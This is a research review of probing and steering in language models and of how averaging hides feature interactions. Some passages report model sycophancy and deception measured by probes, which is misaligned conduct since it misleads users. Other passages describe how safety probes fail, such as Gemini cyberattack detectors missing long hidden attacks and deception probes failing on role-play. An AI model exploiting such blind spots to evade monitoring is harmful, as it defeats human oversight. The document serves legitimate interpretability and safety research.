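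When a feature is either present or absent, adding a constant and an increasing activation function to the probe does not help. Neither changes how the inputs rank by score, so they cannot separate two groups that the weighted sum leaves mixed.

The number of neurons needed grows quadratically with k because the probe must be right for every combination of k features. If the interfering terms have random signs, they partly cancel and add up to only about √(k/d), so a number of neurons proportional to k is enough for typical inputs. A linear probe that makes occasional errors can therefore read many more features than the theorem guarantees. Its errors would fall on inputs where many of the interfering terms happen to have the same sign.

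The formula also shows that a probe's weights don't have to match the direction in which the network stores the feature. They only have to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) read "cat" without interference, and (0, 1) reads "happy". But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises the reading for "cat" by 2 and lowers the one for "happy" by 1. A researcher who uses an accurate probe's weights as a steering direction may change other features as well.

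### Stronger probes

The usual objection to training more powerful nonlinear probes, even if they can recover more, is that they may compute the property themselves. A large network can learn to judge a text's sentiment from the words alone, so its success on another model's activations need not reveal anything about that model. Lee and colleagues give Hewitt and Manning's 2019 work on syntax as an example of this caution, which kept the probe linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences.

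A linear probe cannot compare a with b by itself. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but the limit applies only to the probe, and a wide layer of random units may already have computed the comparison. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, and on the raw input, shows how much of the accuracy is available without training the network.

Hewitt and Liang introduced another safeguard, the control task, in 2019. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, so that a banana might always count as blue, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. If the probe does equally well, its accuracy does not come from information in the activations about each object.

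*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used such controls for small nonlinear probes that predicted the typical colour of an object. In six language models, the correct colour was among the probe's top ten predictions for 82 to 88 per cent of test examples. With shuffled colours, the figure was 88 to 99 per cent. The data contain only about eight colours, so ten predictions can cover nearly all of them. The control prevented a false positive, but with so few colours the test could not have detected colour information even if the activations contained it.

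Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which nonlinear probes have a principled justification. They start from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. The output scores are a linear function of the final activation vector h. A second network could store A·h instead, for any invertible matrix A, and undo the change in its output weights. It could also add a constant vector and correct for it in the output biases. The two networks would behave identically, so if a fair family of probes contains a probe for one network's coordinates, it should also contain the equivalent probe for the other's.

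Lee and Kondor also require a probe family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. They prove that only polynomials up to some maximum degree meet both requirements. For example, in one dimension, if the list contains h², shifting h by 1 gives h² + 2h + 1, so the list must also contain h and a constant. If it contains tanh(h), rescaling h gives tanh(2h), tanh(3h) and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, so the list would have to be infinite. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes are the family of degree 2.

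A full quadratic probe on 768 activations has about 296,000 coefficients, so it easily overfits. Keeping only a few products of activations would make it smaller, but which products matter depends on the coordinates. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, a probe restricted to 50 products fell to an R² of −18.3 after a change of coordinates. They recommend multiplying two weighted sums of the activations and adding a third. This probe has about 2,300 coefficients and keeps the same form in any coordinates.

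The argument is exact only for the final layer. It does not apply to the neurons of an MLP, for example, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before applying it would change the result.

A probe can also meet these requirements and still compute the property itself. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes can tell if a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes on single words in three small Pythia models and combined the scores for the two words. In the largest model, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.755, which is the chance that a random agreeing pair gets a higher score than a random disagreeing one. The recommended product of two weighted sums had an AUROC of 0.955. But the subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the model could not have compared them. It had only represented the number of each word, and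 the probe did the comparison.

### Steering when the answer is not readable

Nadaf's main experiment examines how reading a property relates to changing behaviour. A function vector is the mean activation over demonstrations of a task minus the mean over prompts without demonstrations. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or giving a word's first letter. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which gives 72 combinations of task and model.

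Nadaf used the logit lens to check whether the answer was already readable. The lens applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers. Nadaf counted it as successful if, at some layer, the first token of the answer was among its ten top-ranked tokens in more than 10 per cent of cases. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10 per cent.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
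|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In the most striking of the ten cases, steering made the base version of Llama name the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the lens was right at most 5.6 per cent of the time. Rescaling and shifting each coordinate before applying the lens hardly helped. In a separate tally of 14 such cases, this made the answer readable in only one. A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units did better and passed its control task in 5 of the 10 cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent with shuffled labels and 8 per cent for the lens.

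These results do not show that linear probes fail. The logit lens uses the fixed weights of the output layer, and Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe, which could have found better weights. Steering was also judged by a looser standard. It counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the lens counted as successful only if its prediction for the next token was the answer. If the model writes another word before the capital, steering succeeds and the lens fails. The steering test is especially lenient for first letters, because an output that just repeats the word contains its first letter.

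The five cases that no decoder could read are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them come from the colour task, where the control made a positive result impossible. The nonlinear probe is also unreliable on the other tasks. For plurals in the base version of Gemma it scored zero, although the lens found the answer 80 per cent of the time without training. One likely reason is that the probe was trained on only about 70 words and tested on plurals that were never answers in its training data.

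Even a perfect decoder might not have found the answer, because all the decoders in this comparison were applied to activations without the function vector. Steering may cause the later layers to look up an answer that the activations did not contain before. This fits Nadaf's finding that when the output layer is applied to the function vectors themselves, at most 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens, averaged over tasks, are correct answers, even though many of these vectors steer very well. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry an instruction to perform the task and do not point towards particular answers.

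A linear probe might easily detect that instruction. The function vector is the difference between two means, so a weighted sum along its direction separates prompts with demonstrations from those without, at least on average. A probe for the task could therefore succeed on activations where a probe for the answer fails.

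## How averaged readouts hide interactions between features

Researchers often build probes and steering vectors by averaging over units, tokens or examples, and then report an average success rate. Either step can hide interactions between features, even when the network's behaviour depends on them. The clearest example is a population of units that only multiply their inputs.

### A population of multiplying units

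Each of N units receives two features, a_i and b_i, and outputs their product, y_i = a_i·b_i. All the features are independent standard normal variables. The best linear model of a single unit's output has an R² of 0, because raising a_i raises the output when b_i is positive and lowers it when b_i is negative.

An observer who sees only the averages ā, b̄ and ȳ can predict almost nothing. Writing each feature as its average plus a deviation gives

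ȳ = ā·b̄ + c,

where c is the average of (a_i − ā)·(b_i − b̄), the covariance of the two features across the units. The averages ā and b̄ determine the first term but contain no information about c. The variance of ȳ is 1/N, and the variance of ā·b̄ is only 1/N². Even the best nonlinear model of the averages therefore explains just 1/N of the variance, or 1 per cent for 100 units. The best linear model explains none of it, so the two look almost equally good, although every unit's output is pure interaction.

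The interaction reappears when an experimenter shifts all the units together. Adding 1 to every a_i leaves the mean output at 0, as does adding 1 to every b_i, but adding 1 to both raises it to 1, the same interaction as in a single unit. Averaging made the interaction smaller in the tanh population, but it doesn't here. The interaction is barely visible in recordings of the undisturbed population because, with 100 units, ā and b̄ are typically around 0.1, and their product is a tenth of the usual fluctuation of ȳ.

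Linear terms appear as soon as the features have nonzero means. If the a_i have mean μ and the b_i have mean ν, then

ȳ = μν + ν·(ā − μ) + μ·(b̄ − ν) + (ā − μ)·(b̄ − ν) + c.

With 100 units and both means at 2, the linear terms explain 88.9 per cent of the variance, and the best nonlinear model explains 89.0 per cent. An observer would report a good linear model in which ā has a slope of 2. The slope for each feature is the mean of the other, so if the mean of the b_i moves to −2, the slope for ā becomes −2. The units still follow the same rule, and a new line fits exactly as well as the old one did, but someone who used the old line to raise the output by raising the a_i would lower it instead.

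### Averaging over examples

Averaging over examples can cancel out a feature's opposite effects. To draw a partial-dependence curve, a common way of explaining a model, a researcher sets one feature to the same value in every example, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If the model computes x₁·x₂, and x₂ is 1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half, the curve for x₁ is flat even though x₁ strongly affects the prediction in every example.

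*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example, a made-up model of power consumption in which the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a weekend. The hour runs from −1 to 1. Between 0 and 0.5, the model's prediction rises by 2.59 on weekdays and by 0.75 at weekends. With equal numbers of weekdays and weekend days, the partial-dependence curve rises by the average, 1.67, which doesn't match the rise on any day in the data.

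Heiß and colleagues measure how much the prediction changes in each example when one feature moves across a narrow interval. At a fixed value of that feature, these changes can differ between examples only if the feature interacts with others. For x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂, the slope for x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5·x₂, so at any fixed x₁ the slope depends only on x₂. They then fit a curve for each of the other features to find which ones explain the variation.

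Under one definition, two features interact if the mean square of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is above zero. This derivative measures how fast the slope for one feature changes with the other. It must be squared before averaging because positive and negative values can cancel. If it is 1 in half the examples and −1 in the rest, its mean is 0 but its mean square is 1.

In simulations with independent features, the method detected the true interactions and few false ones. In a model of power consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, it detected interactions between solar radiation and all six other features. The interaction with temperature raises predicted consumption on dark, cold days, plausibly because of heating and lighting, and on bright, hot days, plausibly because of cooling. The method becomes less reliable when features are strongly correlated or when three or more of them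 interact.

Steering vectors involve averaging over examples twice, once to compute the vector and once to score it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference between activations for answers that show it and answers that do not, and added this vector to the residual stream on new prompts. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all seven shifted the model towards the intended answers when averaged over the behaviours. But in about a third of the examples the model shifted the other way, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

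An average can hide the examples on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises the score by 2 on two thirds of examples and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean effect is an increase of 1. The model's scores for a given prompt involve no sampling, so these reversals are not random measurement error. The vector's effect must depend on something in the prompt, which means the vector and the prompt interact. However, some of the reversals may be tiny, and when half the examples reverse, the vector may have little to do with the behaviour.

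Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and for those where the two kinds of activation were clearly separated along the vector. More data does not help when these directions vary widely. With 200 to 500 examples, drawing a new sample hardly changed the vector (cosine similarity was above 0.99), so researchers can estimate the mean precisely even if it describes few of the examples.

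Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes this unreliability to using a single direction for behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. The results fit this explanation, but steering could also be unreliable if a behaviour had one clean direction and later layers responded to it differently from prompt to prompt.

### Averaging over tokens

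Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 tokens a score, and the scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Raising one token's score by 10 moves the mean by 0.01, which is too small to notice because the standard error of the mean is 0.032. The change is easy to see in the maximum, because the highest of 1,000 noise scores is usually only a little above 3. The mean is better for detecting evidence spread over the whole text. Adding 0.2 to every score moves the mean by more than six standard errors, but it moves the maximum by 0.2, which is less than the maximum usually varies.

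Averaging over tokens can also hide whether two features occurred together. Suppose features a and b each equal 1 at 10 of a text's 1,000 tokens and 0 at the rest. Both averages are 0.01 whether the features occur at the same 10 tokens or never occur at the same token. A linear probe on these two features cannot distinguish the two cases, even if it scores each token separately, because averaging its scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activations. To detect that the features occurred together, the network or the probe has to combine them nonlinearly at each token before the averaging.

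Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on such requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

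| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
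| Highest token, weights from attention training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

Both linear rows use probes trained with mean pooling. The individual token scores therefore contained the evidence, and averaging removed it. Attention pooling also failed unless its training included long prompts, which made training take 22 times as much compute.

Using the maximum token score produces more false alarms on longer texts, because more tokens mean more chances for a high score. In the noise example, a threshold of 4.5 gives a false alarm on 0.3 per cent of texts with 1,000 tokens and on 97 per cent of texts with a million. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the noise without diluting a short request very much.

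Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared pooling methods for several behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Mean pooling with logistic regression was best at detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on conversations unlike the training data, while last-token probes reached 0.69. Whether the stakes are high depends on the whole situation. For sycophancy, last-token probes did best, with an AUROC of 0.88, and mean-pooled probes did worst. In the sycophancy data, a professor claims, for example, that Bishkek is in Germany, and the honest and sycophantic replies differ only in the final country name.

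In other comparisons, the best pooling method also depends on the task. In tests of Qwen2.5-14B in *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), averaging reached 85 per cent accuracy on a banking classification task and the last token 34 per cent, but on next-token prediction the last token scored 91 and averaging 54. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token was best for detecting environmental content and the maximum was best for social and governance content. Poor performance by a mean-pooled probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

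### Redundant components and self-repair

Two components of a network can be redundant, so that either one alone is enough to produce the right answer. Switching off one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time concludes that neither matters. Switching off both destroys the answer. If the researcher instead switches each off at random half of the time and averages the results, each component appears to contribute half of the answer, when in fact it contributes all of it if the other component is off and nothing if the other is on.

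Trained networks contain such backups, which compensate when the main component is removed. This is called self-repair. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured it in GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences. In one, Alice and Bob have gone to a shop and Alice hands a book to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved (each layer has several heads, which run in parallel). Three primary heads promote "Bob", eight backup heads can do the same, and two negative heads suppress names that other heads have begun to copy.

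Erramilli recorded the score for "Bob" minus the score for "Alice". On one prompt template, removing the primary heads lowered this margin by 0.46, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.35. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower it by 0.81, but it fell by 1.87. If the margin started at 1.5, the additive prediction would leave Bob ahead, but the actual drop would put Alice ahead.

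The negative heads interact with the primary ones even more strongly. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, removing the negative heads raised the margin by 2.27, and removing the primary heads lowered it by 0.30. If these effects simply added, removing both would have raised the margin by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, because the negative heads have little left to suppress once the primary heads are gone.

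Scores averaged over many interventions can make a large interaction look unimportant. Erramilli also removed 239 combinations of heads and tested how well models predicted the margin for combinations left out of the fitting. A model with separate effects for the three groups had an R² of 0.75. Adding the interaction between primary and backup heads raised R² to only 0.77, although this interaction more than doubles the damage when both groups are missing. Adding the interaction between primary and negative heads raised it to 0.89. Few of the combinations completely removed both the primary and backup groups, so the average error hardly reflects the damage in that case.

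### Methods that measure interactions

The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and 64 components already form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Practical methods instead change many components or words at once, in random or carefully chosen combinations, on the assumption that only a few interactions are large.

Erramilli tested this approach on an artificial system with 64 components whose effects were known in advance. Of the 2,080 possible single and pair effects, only four were nonzero: two single effects, one pure interaction and one redundant pair. Additive methods stayed below an R² of 0.5 even with 256 measurements, because they had no terms for pairs. A sparse regression that included the products of all pairs identified the right pairs and predicted new combinations almost perfectly, using 64 measurements for smaller pushes and 72 for larger ones. The test favoured the regression,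 because the system had no interactions beyond pairs and the regression worked with the right components from the start.

Interactions between words can be just as important. The review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive, though "never" and "fails" both sound negative. Suppose a model's score is 0 with neither word, −1 with either one alone, and 1 with both. The separate effects add up to −2, so the interaction is 1 − (−2) = 3. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 2 when "fails" is present, so on average it raises the score by 0.5. The same is true of adding "fails". The best additive explanation therefore gives both words positive weights, and it accounts for only 18 per cent of the variance over the four combinations.

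Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this sentence as their running example, and report that both words do get positive scores in standard additive explanations. Their method writes a model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the words. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that a limited number of runs can identify the few large terms. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, such as words, while SPEX handles about 1,000. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's output up to 20 per cent more accurately than additive methods did.

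Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92 per cent of the time, rejecting the correct statement that one should not pull the lever. An additive explanation attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

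SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of words has a large joint effect, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In the paper's tests, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one word from such a group also had a large effect. Decision trees find these nested effects easily, so ProxySPEX trains trees to imitate the language model and reads the interactions off the trees. This works less well if the interactions are not nested.

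The resulting explanations were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than an additive model fitted to the same runs. The additive model stopped improving with more runs, while ProxySPEX kept getting better. SPEX often did worse than the additive model when it had few runs. So a comparison with too little data can favour the additive model even when interactions are large. This may have happened with some of the nonlinear models of brain recordings.

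Butler and colleagues used the same method to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama 3.1 8B while it answered history questions. Pruning this way left the models more accurate than pruning with additive scores. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers.

### Where additive models do well

Additive models are sometimes good enough. Erramilli steered Qwen2.5-7B with eight directions, one at each of eight layers, and measured its tendency to refuse a request. An additive model predicted the effects of new combinations, at a steering strength not used for fitting, with an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise products left the R² at 0.983 and slightly increased the mean absolute error. Given the uncertainty, the products could still reduce that error by up to 5.7 per cent, but there was no sign of a large interaction.

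All eight directions, however, represent the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The experiment shows that the effects of pushing along this contrast at different layers are nearly additive. It does not test how refusal depends on two different features, such as the topic of a request and its stated purpose.

Whether a computation looks additive also depends on the features researchers use to describe it. Erramilli studied small transformers compiled from known programs, including one that detects the letter A followed by B. An additive model of this network is exact when it uses the coordinate that records whether the pattern is present. With only the current and previous letters as features, an additive model explains about half of the variance, and adding their products raises the R² to 1. Likewise, a later layer can use the output of the "red circle" neuron described earlier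 additively, even though the neuron itself combines its inputs nonadditively.

### When averaging loses nothing relevant

The argument for linear surrogates also depends on premise (4), that whatever is linear at the level of averages drives the network's behaviour. Averaging loses no information relevant to a behaviour if that behaviour depends on the units only through their average. In that case, any two states with the same average lead to the same behaviour, however much their individual units differ.

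If the network's output in the product population is ȳ, recording ȳ instead of the separate y_i loses nothing that matters for the output. With 100 units, recording ā and b̄ instead loses 99 per cent of the variance, because they do not determine c. So when a network's output depends on an average, researchers have to measure the right average. The criterion does not guarantee linearity either, since the output could be an alarm that goes off when ȳ passes a threshold.

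Now suppose the output depends on one conjunction, the product in unit 7. The average ȳ explains only 1/N of the variance of this output, or 1 per cent for 100 units and 0.01 per cent for 10,000. As the population grows, its average becomes more predictable but less informative about any single unit. Attention creates such products, and surrogates with frozen attention leave them out.

The compiled transformers show that a good fit to the activations can be misleading. In another version of the program that detects A followed by B, Erramilli replaced the detector's coordinates with an additive reconstruction from the two letters. The reconstruction captured 93 per cent of the variance of those coordinates but restored the network's output only to an R² of about 0.55. It was accurate in the common case where the pattern is absent, but failed in the rare cases where the pattern is present,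 which are the ones the program is meant to detect. A reconstruction with pair products restored the output completely.

Results from trained language models are mixed. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama with a difference of means computed from averaged tokens, and measured the effect on both the model's judgement of a text's stakes and its own writing. On unfamiliar conversations, pushing by twice the difference of means moved the model's judgement by 1.34, where 1 is the difference between texts that really have low and high stakes. Its replies hardly changed, going from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. On conversations like the training data, the same method moved the replies from 4.1 to 7.5.

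For sycophancy, the model's judgements and its behaviour moved in opposite directions. At one push size, the model judged unfamiliar texts less sycophantic, while the sycophancy score of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.4 and their coherence fell sharply. A single language model scored only 24 replies per setting, so the exact values are uncertain. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the right measure depends on whether the goal is to monitor a model or to change what it does.

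A probe's accuracy at detecting a property does not reliably predict how well its direction steers a model either. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes on averaged activations were less accurate than attention-pooled probes, but their directions steered the models better than those of unregularised attention probes. In the monkey recordings, too, the neural activity was close to linear, but the best decoding of movement was nonlinear. Researchers therefore need to test premise (4) separately for each behaviour they care about.

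### Checks for hidden interactions

The most direct check is to change two features separately and then together. In the product population with zero means, changing either feature alone has no effect, but changing both has an effect of 1. With many features, random combinations replace the pairwise tests, but some combinations must be held out of the fitting. If two components always change together in the fitted data, only new combinations can show which of them matters, whatever the method.

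Varying the size of a push shows the range over which a linear description holds. In the product population, doubling the push on both features quadruples the effect, while doubling it on one feature alone still has no effect, so joint pushes should also be tested at several sizes. If a linear description fails for larger pushes, the features do not necessarily interact. In a small transformer that Erramilli trained on artificial sequences, predictions from slopes had an R² of 0.82 for large pushes. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor raised it to 0.96. Most of the error came from overestimating the effects by a similar factor, which a handful of extra measurements can correct.

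Very strong pushes, however, reveal little about how a model works under normal conditions. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering almost always shifted the model's scores, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

Splitting an average into groups can reveal opposite effects. Among multiplying units with a positive b_i, the best-fitting line for the output has a slope of 0.8 in a_i, while among the others the slope is −0.8. This split requires knowing that b_i matters. A researcher who doesn't know this can still plot the effect of the same change on every example instead of reporting only the mean. It also helps to report the highest score or the highest-scoring short window alongside the mean when averaging over tokens, and to repeat the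 analysis on smaller groups when averaging over neurons.

Shifting the inputs tests whether the slopes depend only on the network or also on the conditions under which they were measured. When the mean of the b_i moved from 2 to −2, the slope for ā changed sign while the R² stayed the same, so a good fit under each condition separately doesn't show that the slopes are stable. The line fitted before the shift has to predict the data from after it. If it fails, the cause may still be something other than an interaction. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on test data built like the training data, but no probe exceeded 0.71 on a set of role-playing dialogues. The probes may have depended on a feature that happened to accompany deception in training.

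The comparison between linear and nonlinear models should also use data from before the averaging. On single units that multiply their inputs, the linear model has an R² of 0 and the nonlinear model has an R² of 1, but on averages of 100 such units the nonlinear model's R² falls to 0.01, while the linear model's stays at 0. A tie on unaveraged data is therefore more informative than a tie on averages, but only if the nonlinear model could have found an interaction. Researchers can check this by adding a known interaction of realistic size to the data and rerunning the analysis. If the nonlinear model misses it, the tie is not evidence that real interactions are absent.
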